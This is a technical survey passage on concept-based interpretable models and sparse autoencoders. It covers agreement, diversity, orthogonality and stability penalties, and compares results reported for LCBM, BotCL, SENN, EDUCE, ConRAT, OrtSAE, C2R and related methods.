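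### Agreement with a main classifier

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, leave the prediction to an ordinary network and attach the concepts as a branch. The concept encoder is a single layer on top of the network's internal features. Another single layer predicts the class from the concepts alone, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. The loss is

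$$L_C(y, \tilde{y}) + \alpha L_R(x, \hat{x}) + \beta L_F(\tilde{y}, s(\psi(x)))$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the main network's prediction, $\psi(x)$ the concept activations and $s(\psi(x))$ the prediction made from them. $L_C$ and $L_R$ are the classification and reconstruction losses. $L_F$ is the agreement term, which penalises differences between the two predictions.

Without concept labels, the main network classified 65.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the concept branch about 59%. The two gave the same answer 90.2% of the time, so for roughly one photograph in ten, the concepts explained a different prediction from the one the user received. Agreement was higher on CIFAR-10 (99.1%) and CUB200 (97.5%). But two classifiers can reach the same answer for different reasons, so even perfect agreement would not show that the main network uses the concepts.

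Editing a concept also has no effect on the main network. When Sarkar and colleagues tested how much strong concepts mattered by setting them to zero, they measured the accuracy of the concept branch. The design suits someone who wants to add explanations to an existing classifier without losing much accuracy and can accept them as commentary on its decisions, but not an auditor who needs to know that the decision was computed from the concepts.

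The branch requires fairly little computation. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took 6.9 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.3 for SENN, and the decoder is unnecessary after training. The decoder seems to help during training. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, but the top images for each concept no longer had anything obvious in common. Sarkar and colleagues show this only with example images from CIFAR-10.

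### A variational objective with concept embeddings

The Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) gives each concept more room. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, train it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x|c)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y|c)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

where $q(c|x)$ is the distribution over concepts that the encoder computes from an image. The first term rewards reconstruction of the image and the second rewards prediction of the class. As in a VAE, the KL term keeps the concepts close to a target distribution, but here each concept is either on or off, and the target specifies how often it should be on.

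For concept $j$, the encoder computes an embedding $\mathbf{c}_j$, a vector of 128 numbers, and compares it with a learned prototype vector $\mathbf{t}_j$. The probability that the concept is on is $\sigma(\mathbf{c}_j \cdot \mathbf{t}_j)$, and the model draws an on/off value $\hat{c}_j$ from it. The score for class $i$ is

$$\sum_j \phi_i(\mathbf{c}_j)\, \hat{c}_j$$

where the network $\phi_i$ computes the concept's weight from its embedding. The decoder likewise receives the embeddings of the active concepts.

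De Santis and colleagues apply the KL term to each concept's average probability over a batch. If the target is 0.2, applying the term to every image would push each probability towards 0.2, so the model would never assign a high probability to a concept that was present. With the average, a concept can have a probability of 1 in 20 images out of 100 and 0 in the rest without any penalty. A probability of 0.2 for all 100 images would also incur no penalty, so the other two terms have to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

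With a ResNet-18 as the underlying image network, the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Ordinary network | LCBM | SENN | BotCL, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 30 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| CUB200 | 200 | 112 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 44.8 | 51.1 |

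LCBM's advantage is greatest when there are few concepts for many classes. De Santis and colleagues report that it trails an ordinary network by no more than 1–2 points, but on CUB200 the gap was 7.4 points. With a vision transformer, a stronger image network, that gap shrank to 0.6. The figures for BotCL are not comparable with those in its own paper, where the contrastive version reached 74.0% on CUB200 under different settings.

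The reconstruction term seems valuable in LCBM. When handwritten digits are labelled only as even or odd, a single on/off concept would be enough to classify them perfectly. LCBM was given ten concepts, and they matched the ten digits. When the label was the sum of two digits, its ten concepts again matched the digits, and it was 1.9 points more accurate than the ordinary network. These are favourable cases, with clean images and as many concepts as digits, but they show that a model can learn recognisable concepts even when the training labels don't identify them.

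### How many concepts

SENN requires only that the number of concepts be small enough for people to read the explanation, but in practice the number needs tuning. Wang and colleagues report that BotCL loses accuracy with too few concepts, while training tends to fail with too many. With 50 concepts, its accuracy was comparable to an ordinary network's when there were fewer than 200 classes, but lower when there were more.

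Even when the true number of concepts is known, a model can do better with more. On the synthetic shapes, where five shapes determine the answer, BotCL reached 83.5% with five concepts and 99.8% with 15. With 15, the concepts also covered their shapes more completely and were less likely to mix several shapes together. Perhaps a model with exactly five has no spare concept when one gets stuck on a mixture or on noise.

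A layer with too many concepts can end up repeating the class labels. Sarkar and colleagues used ten concepts for the ten categories of CIFAR-10, and each concept represented a single category. Explaining that an image is a cat because the cat concept is active adds nothing to the prediction. On ImageNet, with 100 concepts for 1,000 classes, some concepts were shared, such as one for the faces of tigers, cheetahs and other cats. The researchers attribute the difference to how much the classes have in common, but the ratio of concepts to classes may also have contributed. A sensible procedure is to train with several numbers of concepts, find where accuracy starts to fall, and check how many classes activate each concept.

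### Scalars, binary values and vectors

A scalar activation suits a concept that comes in degrees, such as size. Concepts that are either present or absent suit a binary value, which a user can easily overwrite. BotCL falls between the two, with continuous activations pushed towards 0 or 1. A vector can describe a concept in more detail. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, the embedding of a "vehicle" concept also records the vehicle's colour and size.

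That extra detail makes LCBM's small number of concepts less impressive. Five active concepts pass on 640 numbers, more than the 512 features a ResNet-18 produces for the whole image. De Santis and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the size of the embedding before levelling off, and they attribute the model's lead over its rivals to the embeddings. So LCBM reaches 57.8% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet using 30 on/off values and their embeddings, whereas BotCL reaches 33.6% using only 30 numbers.

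### Leakage

Leakage occurs when activations carry information about the answer beyond the concept they seem to represent. Suppose people call concept 4 "yellow head", and its activation is about 0.91 for one yellow-headed species and 0.84 for another. A weight of 100 turns the 0.07 difference into 7 points of score, enough to determine which of the two the model predicts. The explanation lists "yellow head" for both species, so it doesn't show how the model told them apart.

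*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that supervised concept models encode information beyond their labelled concepts, and that the natural remedies do not fully work. This is leakage; in Almudévar and colleagues' terms, the variables do not encode *only* their concepts. Leakage is harder even to define in unsupervised models, because it can only be judged against the name someone later gives the concept.

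In BotCL, a concept's activation unintentionally reflects how much of the image the concept occupies, as well as whether it is present. The model adds up the attention the concept receives across the image and passes the total through the tanh function, which levels off at 1. A total of 0.5 gives an activation of 0.46, and a total of 2 gives 0.96, so a feature that occupies more of the image tends to have a higher activation. The classifier evidently uses this information, because Wang and colleagues found that pushing activations harder towards 0 or 1 lowered accuracy, which they attribute to the loss of information such as area.

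Rounding every activation to 0 or 1 and measuring the loss of accuracy is a simple test, but it detects only leakage through intermediate values. A model could still assign each species an arbitrary pattern of zeros and ones. A more demanding test is to collect photographs that people agree are alike with respect to a concept, such as all having yellow heads, and train a small classifier to predict the species from that concept's activation alone. If the classifier does better than always guessing the most common species, the activation carries information about the species beyond the concept it is named for.

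The side routes in the other designs need their own tests. In LCBM, two images may both activate "vehicle", yet the concept may count strongly towards "fire engine" in only one of them because its embedding records the colour red. Replacing the embedding of every active concept with its prototype would remove such details, and the drop in accuracy would indicate how much the model relied on them. The corresponding test in SENN fixes the relevance scores at their averages for each class. Accuracy should drop somewhat in both cases, since these models are designed to adapt their weights to the input, but a large drop would mean that the list of active concepts explains little of the prediction.

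### Concept layers in language models

All of these models classify images, but Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) applies the idea to a large language model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model can trace each token it generates to concepts people can understand, as well as to its input and training data. Users can suppress or amplify a concept without retraining. The company says the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

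Some of Steerling-8B's concepts had no explicit training target. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of them, including British spelling, typographical errors, the word "you" across six languages, and numbers written out in words. One responds to broken Unicode (the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text file), which few people would have thought to include in a list of concepts to label.

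## Diversity: keeping concepts different from one another

The task loss can encourage duplicate concepts. If the yellow head is the best clue to the species, each duplicate gives the classifier another slightly different measurement of it. One concept may instead determine the prediction while the rest contribute nothing. In both cases, the explanation makes the model appear to rely on more distinct concepts than it does.

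Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, measured how much concepts overlap when nothing keeps them apart. Their text classifier selects an excerpt of three to ten words for each of ten concepts, decides from the excerpt whether the concept is present, and predicts the text's category from the ten yes/no values alone. After training this model, they trained a separate classifier to identify which concept each excerpt was selected for. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the separate classifier was right only 25.9% of the time. The original model still classified 97.4% of the entries correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the overlap.

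### A classifier that must tell concepts apart

EDUCE's remedy is to make this test part of the training. A concept classifier receives $s_c$, the average word vector of an excerpt, and has to predict the number $c$ of the concept that selected it. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\sum_c z_c \log p(c \mid s_c)$$

where $z_c$ is 1 if concept $c$ is present and 0 otherwise. The labels cost nothing, because every excerpt comes with the number of its concept. If two concepts always select the same excerpts, the classifier can only guess between them, at a cost of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, per excerpt. The cost approaches zero when each concept's excerpts form a recognisable group, so the penalty rewards consistency as well as diversity.

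With this penalty, the separate classifier identified 82.4% of the DBpedia excerpts, and the model's own accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. On a set of news articles, the share identified rose from 31% to 78%, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. An ordinary network that read the whole text was more accurate than the model without the penalty, by 1.4 points on DBpedia and 3.9 on the news, so the yes/no bottleneck reduced accuracy more than the penalty did. The test measures the same thing that the training rewards, so the improvement in separation is less surprising than it looks.

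The model can also reduce the penalty by switching concepts off, because only concepts that are present count towards it. Bouchacourt and Denoyer welcome this to a degree, because it shortens the explanations. In an experiment on beer reviews, they added a small term that discourages concepts from being always on or always off.

### Sparse activations

The self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola relies on sparsity for its diversity. A common way to make activations sparse is an L1 penalty, $\sum_k |h_k(x)|$, which adds up the sizes of all the activations for an input. It discourages activity but does not compare the concepts with one another. If concepts 4 and 11 are duplicates, activations of 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same penalty as 1 and 0, so the penalty does not push the model to merge them. A model could also use concept 4 for yellow heads that face left and concept 11 for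 those that face right, with only one active at a time.

Bouchacourt and Denoyer tried an L1 penalty in place of their concept classifier. The separate classifier then identified 44% of the DBpedia excerpts and 56% of the news excerpts, better than with no penalty but far below EDUCE. Task accuracy was also lower than EDUCE's on both datasets. Sparsity helps keep explanations short, but it is a poor substitute for a penalty that compares concepts.

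### Overlap between text spans

When concepts select spans of text, the simplest comparison is to count the words they share. Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, do this in a model called ConRAT, which selects one span of fixed length $\ell$ for each concept. The selections form a table $M$ with a row for each concept and a column for each word, containing 1 where the span includes the word and 0 elsewhere. The overlap penalty is

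$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \|MM^\top - \ell I\|_F^2$$

The entry of $MM^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of words that spans $i$ and $j$ share. Subtracting $\ell I$ removes each span's overlap with itself, and the squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of the remaining entries. Two ten-word spans that share four words add $2 \times 4^2 = 32$ to the penalty.

But two concepts can describe the same thing without overlapping, as with "smells of lemon" and "a citrus aroma". ConRAT therefore also penalizes the average cosine similarity between the vectors that represent the selected spans. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

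Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on beer reviews with only the overall verdict as a label. They then compared its spans with sentences that people had marked as being about appearance, aroma, palate, taste or the beer overall. With five concepts and ten-word spans, the average F1 score was 26.9. It fell to 18.4 without the overlap penalty and 17.0 without the cosine penalty, so each penalty adds something the other doesn't. Removing either one raised prediction accuracy from 89.6% to about 91%. The researchers attribute this increase to spurious correlations. A simpler explanation would be that spans free to overlap can all cover the most predictive words.

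### Similarity between image features

BotCL applies the cosine comparison to images, in a term that Wang and colleagues call mutual distinctiveness. For each concept, they take the photographs in a batch where its activation is above average and combine the image features from the regions where the model finds it. This gives a vector $\bar v_i$ for concept $i$, and the penalty for $k$ concepts is

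$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(\bar v_i, \bar v_j)$$

Suppose three concepts have the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$. All have length 1, so the cosines are the dot products, which are 0.8 for the first and second vectors, 0 for the first and third, and 0.6 for the second and third. The penalty is their mean, 0.467. Training can reduce it by turning the second vector away from the others.

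Because the cosines keep their signs, the penalty can fall below zero. If the three vectors are 120 degrees apart, every cosine is −0.5 and so is the mean. For $n$ vectors of length 1,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j) = \Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 - n$$

so the mean reaches its minimum, $-1/(n-1)$, whenever the vectors add up to zero. Unfortunately, duplicates can add up to zero too. With two concepts at $(1, 0)$ and two at $(-1, 0)$, the mean is −1/3, the lowest possible value for four concepts, even though each concept has an exact copy. This cannot happen if the image features are never negative, as is the case after many network layers. The mean is then zero only if all the vectors are at right angles.

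Squaring the cosines closes the loophole, because opposite vectors no longer cancel out duplicates. In the original example, the squares are 0.64, 0 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.333. But now the penalty cannot reach zero, since a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. The best that three vectors can do is 0.25, with the 120-degree arrangement. In general, the mean square for $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$, is at least

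$$\frac{n - d}{d(n - 1)}$$

A designer with more concepts than dimensions should compare the penalty with this minimum, not with zero. BotCL's main experiments use fewer concepts than dimensions (at most 50 concepts with 128-dimensional features), but a typical sparse autoencoder has 65,536 features for the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats strict orthogonality as unattainable and aims for approximate orthogonality. This is easy to achieve on average, because the minimum for this autoencoder is about 0.0004, equivalent to a typical cosine of 0.02, and random directions nearly reach it.

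### Separation between classes

Instead of comparing concepts with one another, a penalty can compare them with images from the wrong class. The image classifier ProtoPNet gives each class its own prototypes, vectors that it compares with patches of the image. Its separation cost is

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{p\, \notin P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z\, \in\, \text{patches}(x_i)} \|z - p\|^2$$

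For each of $n$ photographs, the penalty uses the smallest distance between any patch $z$ and any prototype $p$ outside $P_{y_i}$, the set of prototypes for the correct species. Because of the minus sign, the penalty falls as this distance grows. A companion term pulls at least one patch towards a prototype of the correct species.

The separation cost does not compare prototypes within a species, so all of a blackbird's prototypes could be copies of its yellow head. It also discourages sharing between species. If two species have yellow heads, a good yellow-head prototype for one will closely match photographs of the other and raise the cost. The separation cost helps classification, but a designer who wants different prototypes within a class also needs a cosine penalty.

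### Feature splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders show two problems that can arise when a model relies on sparsity to separate its features. In feature splitting, a general feature breaks up into narrower ones, such as "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry", and no single feature represents the general concept. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some examples of the concept. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead.

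*A is for Absorption* (2024) traces the gaps to the sparsity penalty with a toy experiment. The experiment used four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and an autoencoder that also had four features. The autoencoder recovered the true features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S".

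Let $f_0$ stand for "starts with S" and $f_1$ for "short", both of length 1, so that the word's activation vector is $f_0 + f_1$. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each needs two activations of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. But if it replaces the "short" feature with the direction $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt2$ and leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive, a single activation of 1.41 reconstructs the vector exactly, and the penalty falls to 1.41. Limiting the number of active features creates the same incentive. If "short" also occurred without "starts with S", the merged direction would reconstruct those cases badly, which is why independent features aren't merged in this way.

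### OrtSAE's orthogonality penalty

The merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with $f_0$, so a penalty on similar directions should make absorption less attractive. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add the term

$$L_{\text{ort}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big(\max_{j \neq i} \cos(w_i, w_j)\Big)^2$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ contributes to the reconstruction and $m$ is the number of features. Only the nearest neighbour counts. By contrast, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises every pair, and 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs. To save more computation, OrtSAE shuffles the features into groups of 8,192 at each step and searches for neighbours only within a group. Two near-duplicates then land in the same group about one step in eight.

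The penalty targets absorption and also composition, in which an autoencoder merges independent features, such as "red" and "square", into "red square". In the main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an average of 70 active features, absorption fell by 65% and composition by 15%. Korznikov and colleagues obtained these results on layer 20 of two language models:

| Language model | Autoencoder | Explained variance | Cosine to nearest feature | Composition | Absorption |
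|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |

Compared with BatchTopK, the same autoencoder without the penalty, OrtSAE roughly halved absorption in both Gemma and Llama. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, fell by 0.007. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains small dictionaries of general features inside larger ones, nearly eliminated absorption in Gemma, but its explained variance fell by 0.032 in Gemma and 0.047 in Llama. It also needs about 50% more computation. OrtSAE is the better choice when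 reconstruction matters most, and Matryoshka is better when gaps in general features would do more harm.

The usual test for absorption uses only spelling. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it, researchers find the features that best detect a word's first letter and count the cases where these features miss it. To test for splitting, they check whether adding another feature raises the F1 score for the letter by more than 0.03. Spelling is convenient because the right answers are known, but it may not represent more abstract concepts.

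### Consistency across examples

Jin and colleagues object that sparsity penalties are computed separately for each input, so they don't penalize an autoencoder for using different features for the same concept on different inputs. Suppose a concept has an activation of 1 on each of 100 words. One feature could represent it on all 100 words, or two features could represent it on 50 words each. Either way, the total L1 penalty is 100 and one feature is active per word.

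Their penalty, C2R, instead measures each feature across the whole batch:

$$L_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2 \big(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_{j(i)}\|\big)$$

Here $Z_i$ lists the activations of feature $i$ over the batch, $j(i)$ is its nearest neighbour in direction, and $\rho_i$ is their cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. In the example, the single feature has a norm of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, while the two halves have norms of $\sqrt{50}$ each, which add up to 14.1, so splitting the feature now increases the penalty. The factor $\rho_i^2$ makes the penalty zero for features at right angles to each other, because otherwise it would also push unrelated concepts to merge.

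Over five seeds on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 100 active features, the absorption score was 0.191 with no penalty, 0.082 with OrtSAE and 0.066 with C2R. The margins of error were about 0.02, so both penalties clearly reduce absorption, but C2R's lead over OrtSAE is uncertain. There was little splitting even without a penalty. The autoencoders needed an average of 1.10 features per letter with no penalty, 1.06 with OrtSAE and 1.04 with C2R, and these differences are within the margins of error. Reconstruction quality hardly changed. C2R's penalty is theoretically guaranteed to discourage absorption only when a certain condition holds, which it did for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs that Jin and colleagues checked.

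### MetaSAEs and decomposable features

Comparing features in pairs can miss a feature that combines several others. A direction that mixes four perpendicular features in equal parts has a cosine of only 0.5 with each of them, even though the four together describe it completely. For example, earlier researchers found that a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

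Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, therefore penalises features that are easy to build from a small set of shared parts. A second autoencoder, the meta-autoencoder, learns to reconstruct the feature directions $w_i$ of the first from a much smaller dictionary. If its reconstruction is $\hat w_i$, the penalty for feature $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|w_i - \hat w_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A perfect reconstruction gives a penalty of 1, and an error of $\|w_i - \hat w_i\| = \sigma$ gives 0.37. Training alternates between ten steps on the main autoencoder, to make its directions harder to reconstruct, and five steps on the meta-autoencoder, to improve its reconstructions.

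Levinson tested nine settings on GPT-2 large, with 20,480 features and 1,800 meta-features. The selected setting reduced the average correlation between features' firing patterns by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6%. The score depends on how well a language model's description of a feature distinguishes real activations from altered ones. Squared reconstruction error also rose, by 9.3%. Putting the reconstructed activations back into GPT-2 increased its prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary autoencoder.

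The improvement is real but not uniform, as only 51.6% of matched features scored higher than their counterparts. The case studies are mixed too. An ordinary autoencoder had one feature for the word "too", which scored 0.727. The new autoencoder separated "too hot" from "me too", as a diversity penalty should, but the resulting features scored 0.681 and 0.174, so more specific features are not necessarily easier to describe.

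### When related concepts are forced apart

Some concepts should be similar. For example, a yellow head and a yellow breast share a colour, so their image features should have a positive cosine similarity. A diversity penalty penalises this similarity, and the model can avoid the penalty by replacing one of the two concepts with another that is less closely related to the other and less useful to people.

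ConRAT seems to have this problem. Antognini and Faltings trained it with different numbers of concepts and kept the five that overlapped least. With 20-word spans, the F1 score against human-marked aspects fell from 44.9 with ten concepts to 32.8 with 20. They suspect that the aspects people care about naturally overlap, so the most dissimilar concepts are the wrong ones to keep. Crowding may also have contributed, because 20 spans of 20 words make 400 words and the average review has only 184.

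Levinson found that at the highest penalty weight tested, features fired together 2.6% to 3.8% more often than without the penalty, and reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty separating directions whose similarity reflected real structure in the data. The lowest weight tested, with a suitable $\sigma^2$, instead reduced the correlation by 3.5% and raised error by only 1.8%.

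C2R's factor $\rho_i^2$ protects unrelated features from the penalty, but not related ones. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress legitimate features whose directions are moderately similar. When they removed the factor, or applied the penalty to all pairs, absorption fell further but reconstruction became much worse.

A more promising remedy is to give related concepts a shared parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical autoencoder in which each general feature has its own small autoencoder that runs only when that feature is active. The model represents "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Corgis and greyhounds can therefore share the "dog" direction, while the orthogonality penalty applies only to the general features.

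Compared with a standard autoencoder, this design improved reconstruction and reduced both absorption and duplication between languages. For the same sentence in English and French, the sets of eight most active features at the final word differed by 8.4 on average, out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder. More than half of the features still differed. These gains come from the whole architecture, not specifically from its penalty.

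### Different vectors that fire together

Most of these penalties compare directions, but an explanation lists activations, and two concepts with very different directions can be active on the same inputs. One reason is that an autoencoder has separate vectors for determining when a feature fires (the encoder vector) and what it adds to the reconstruction (the decoder vector). If two features share the encoder vector $(1, 1)$ but have the decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, they always fire together even though their decoder directions are orthogonal.

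Muchane and colleagues use a bi-orthogonality penalty, which compares the encoder vector of each feature with the decoder vectors of all the others:

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \frac{\|ED - \text{diag}(ED)\|_F}{m^2 - m}$$

The rows of $E$ are the encoder vectors, the columns of $D$ are the decoder vectors, and $m$ is the number of general features. Subtracting the diagonal leaves only the comparisons between different features. In the example above, each feature's encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with the other feature's decoder vector, so the problem increases the penalty. If the penalty were zero and we ran the encoder on the reconstruction, each feature's response would depend only on its own contribution.

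There is little evidence that the penalty helps. The researchers removed it in a smaller experiment on Gemma's vocabulary vectors and examined the features by eye. They concluded that it was not necessary for interpretability or for learning a hierarchy, but kept it because it reduced the number of dead features (those that never fire). The penalty was originally meant to make features easier to combine, but they say they don't know how to measure whether it does.

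Even bi-orthogonal features will fire together if their concepts occur together in the data. A penalty can target this directly by comparing activations. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) does so with the term

$$\|\text{Corr}(d) - I\|_F^2$$

where $\text{Corr}(d)$ contains the correlations between all pairs of the model's outputs over a batch. The paper also gives a separate term for orthogonal weight vectors, $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$, and leaves it out of its experiments. The correlation penalty catches concepts that always fire together whatever their directions, but it also penalises beds and lamps for appearing in the same rooms. It is therefore suitable only if the designer believes that the true concepts are nearly uncorrelated. Otherwise, a safer approach is to measure the correlations after training and inspect the most strongly correlated pairs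 by hand.

### Distinct but meaningless directions

A set of vectors can be almost perfectly diverse without representing meaningful concepts. Among 65,536 random directions in Gemma's activation space, each would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with its nearest neighbour. OrtSAE reached 0.112, and Korznikov and colleagues note that this approaches the level of an untrained autoencoder. OrtSAE's features are certainly not random, since they reconstruct the activations well, but the low cosine alone could not establish that. Good reconstruction does not show that the features are meaningful either, because rotating a set of perpendicular features preserves their angles and the information they carry.

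The interpretability scores suggest that how separate features are has little to do with how readable they are. In the five-seed comparison by Jin and colleagues, OrtSAE more than halved absorption, while the share of activations that a language model could predict from a feature's description stayed at 93%. C2R also scored 93%. The test may partly explain this. Muchane and colleagues consider general-purpose automated scores misleading, especially for abstract features, and a description such as "words starting with S" can score well even if the feature misses a few of those words.

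EDUCE ties its concepts more closely to content, because each concept's excerpts must belong together. This worked for most of the news concepts that Bouchacourt and Denoyer show, including sports events, finance and government. But one concept selected "his ever-growing swimming", "launch of a video display chip" and "illegality of downloading", and the researchers could not define it clearly. In their beer experiment, 97% of the text selected by one concept was about appearance and 92% of the text selected by another was about smell. However, that model had trained on separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate and taste, which provided a good deal of information about what the concepts should be.

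ConRAT is a better test of what a model can find without such hints, since it was trained on only the overall verdict. With ten concepts cut to five and spans of 20 words, it had an F1 score of 44.9. The best competing method, which was trained separately on each aspect, scored 34.8. But ConRAT also used a teacher network, and Antognini and Faltings matched its concepts to the aspects by hand. Half of the words it selected still fell outside the sentences people had marked for the corresponding aspect.

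## Stability: keeping concepts and explanations steady

In work on concept-based models, "stability" can mean three different things, and a model can have any one of them without the others. The model may give two nearly identical photographs about the same relevance scores. A concept may keep its meaning across inputs, so that concept 7 represents wing bars in every photograph that activates it. Or a second training run with a different seed may produce the same 20 concepts. Each kind of stability has its own penalties and tests, so the designer needs to decide which one the application requires. For example, a doctor who has to justify a single diagnosis depends mostly on steady relevance scores. A scientist who reports a learned concept as a discovery needs it to reappear when others repeat the training.

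In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction for concepts fitted to an already trained image network. They test separately whether repeated fits find the same concept and whether a small change in the image alters the concept's measured influence on the prediction.

### SENN's penalty on changing relevance scores

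SENN, the self-explaining network, computes its prediction as $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x)$, where $h$ gives the concept activations and $\theta$ the relevance scores. If the relevance scores were constants, the chain rule would give $\nabla f = \theta^\top J_h$, where the Jacobian $J_h$ lists how much each activation changes with each pixel. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise any departure from this:

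$$L_\theta = \|\nabla f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\|$$

The relevance scores do vary with the image, so the product rule adds a second part to the gradient, $\nabla f = \theta^\top J_h + h^\top J_\theta$. The first part cancels, leaving

$$L_\theta = \|J_\theta^\top h\| = \Big\|\sum_i h_i \nabla\theta_i\Big\|$$

The penalty therefore limits changes in the relevance scores. It no longer contains the derivatives of the concept encoder, so it does not limit how abruptly the activations can change.

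An example with one input and one concept, $h(x) = x$, shows how this works. If $\theta(x) = \sin(10x)$, its derivative at $x = 1$ is $10\cos(10)$, and the penalty is about 8.4. The relevance score is −0.54 there, but it reaches −1.00 at $x = 1.1$ and +0.42 at $x = 1.3$, so a modest change in the input reverses the explanation. If $\theta(x) = 2 + 0.1x$, the penalty is 0.1 and the score moves only from 2.10 to 2.13 over the same range.

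At $x = 0$ the penalty is zero for any $\theta$, because the activation multiplies the derivative, even though the relevance score $\theta(x) = \sin(10x)$ changes fastest there. In general, the penalty does not constrain the relevance scores of inactive concepts. This does not harm the prediction, since an inactive concept contributes nothing to it, but a user who reads the relevance scores may still see them change sharply.

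The stability penalty can also miss unstable relevance scores when concepts are duplicates. If two concepts always have the same activation, their relevance scores could be $1 + \sin(10x)$ and $1 - \sin(10x)$. The sine terms cancel in the sum, so the penalty is zero even though each score changes rapidly. A diversity penalty helps by discouraging such duplicates.

### The local Lipschitz test

To measure stability after training, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search the neighbourhood $B_\epsilon(x)$ of an input for the point that changes the explanation most, relative to the change in the concepts:

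$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\|\theta(x) - \theta(x')\|}{\|h(x) - h(x')\|}$$

This is a local version of a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. For $\theta(x) = \sin(10x)$ and a very small neighbourhood, the local constant is about 8.4 at $x = 1$ and 10 at $x = 0$, so the test detects the instability that the penalty misses. When inputs are discrete, a weaker version compares each example only with its neighbours in the dataset.

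In experiments, SENN was much more stable by this measure than popular methods that explain a finished model, such as LIME and SHAP. Faint random noise on a handwritten digit changed an ordinary network's predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the explanations from those methods. On COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for reoffending, the penalised model gave more consistent explanations than the unpenalised one for two people who differed only in recorded race.

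But a bad model can score well because of the denominator. If an encoder's activations jump between similar images, $\|h(x) - h(x')\|$ increases and the ratio falls. The ratio also depends on scale. Multiplying every activation by 10 and dividing every relevance score by 10 leaves the predictions and the penalty unchanged, but reduces $\hat L$ a hundredfold. To compare two models fairly, one has to put their activations on the same scale and report how much the activations change between similar images.

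### The cost in accuracy, and an alternative

On the MNIST digits, SENN classified 99.11% of test images correctly without the stability penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting, $\lambda = 1$. On two small tabular datasets, accuracy often rose with the penalty, which "Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" attributes to its smoothing effect on the model.

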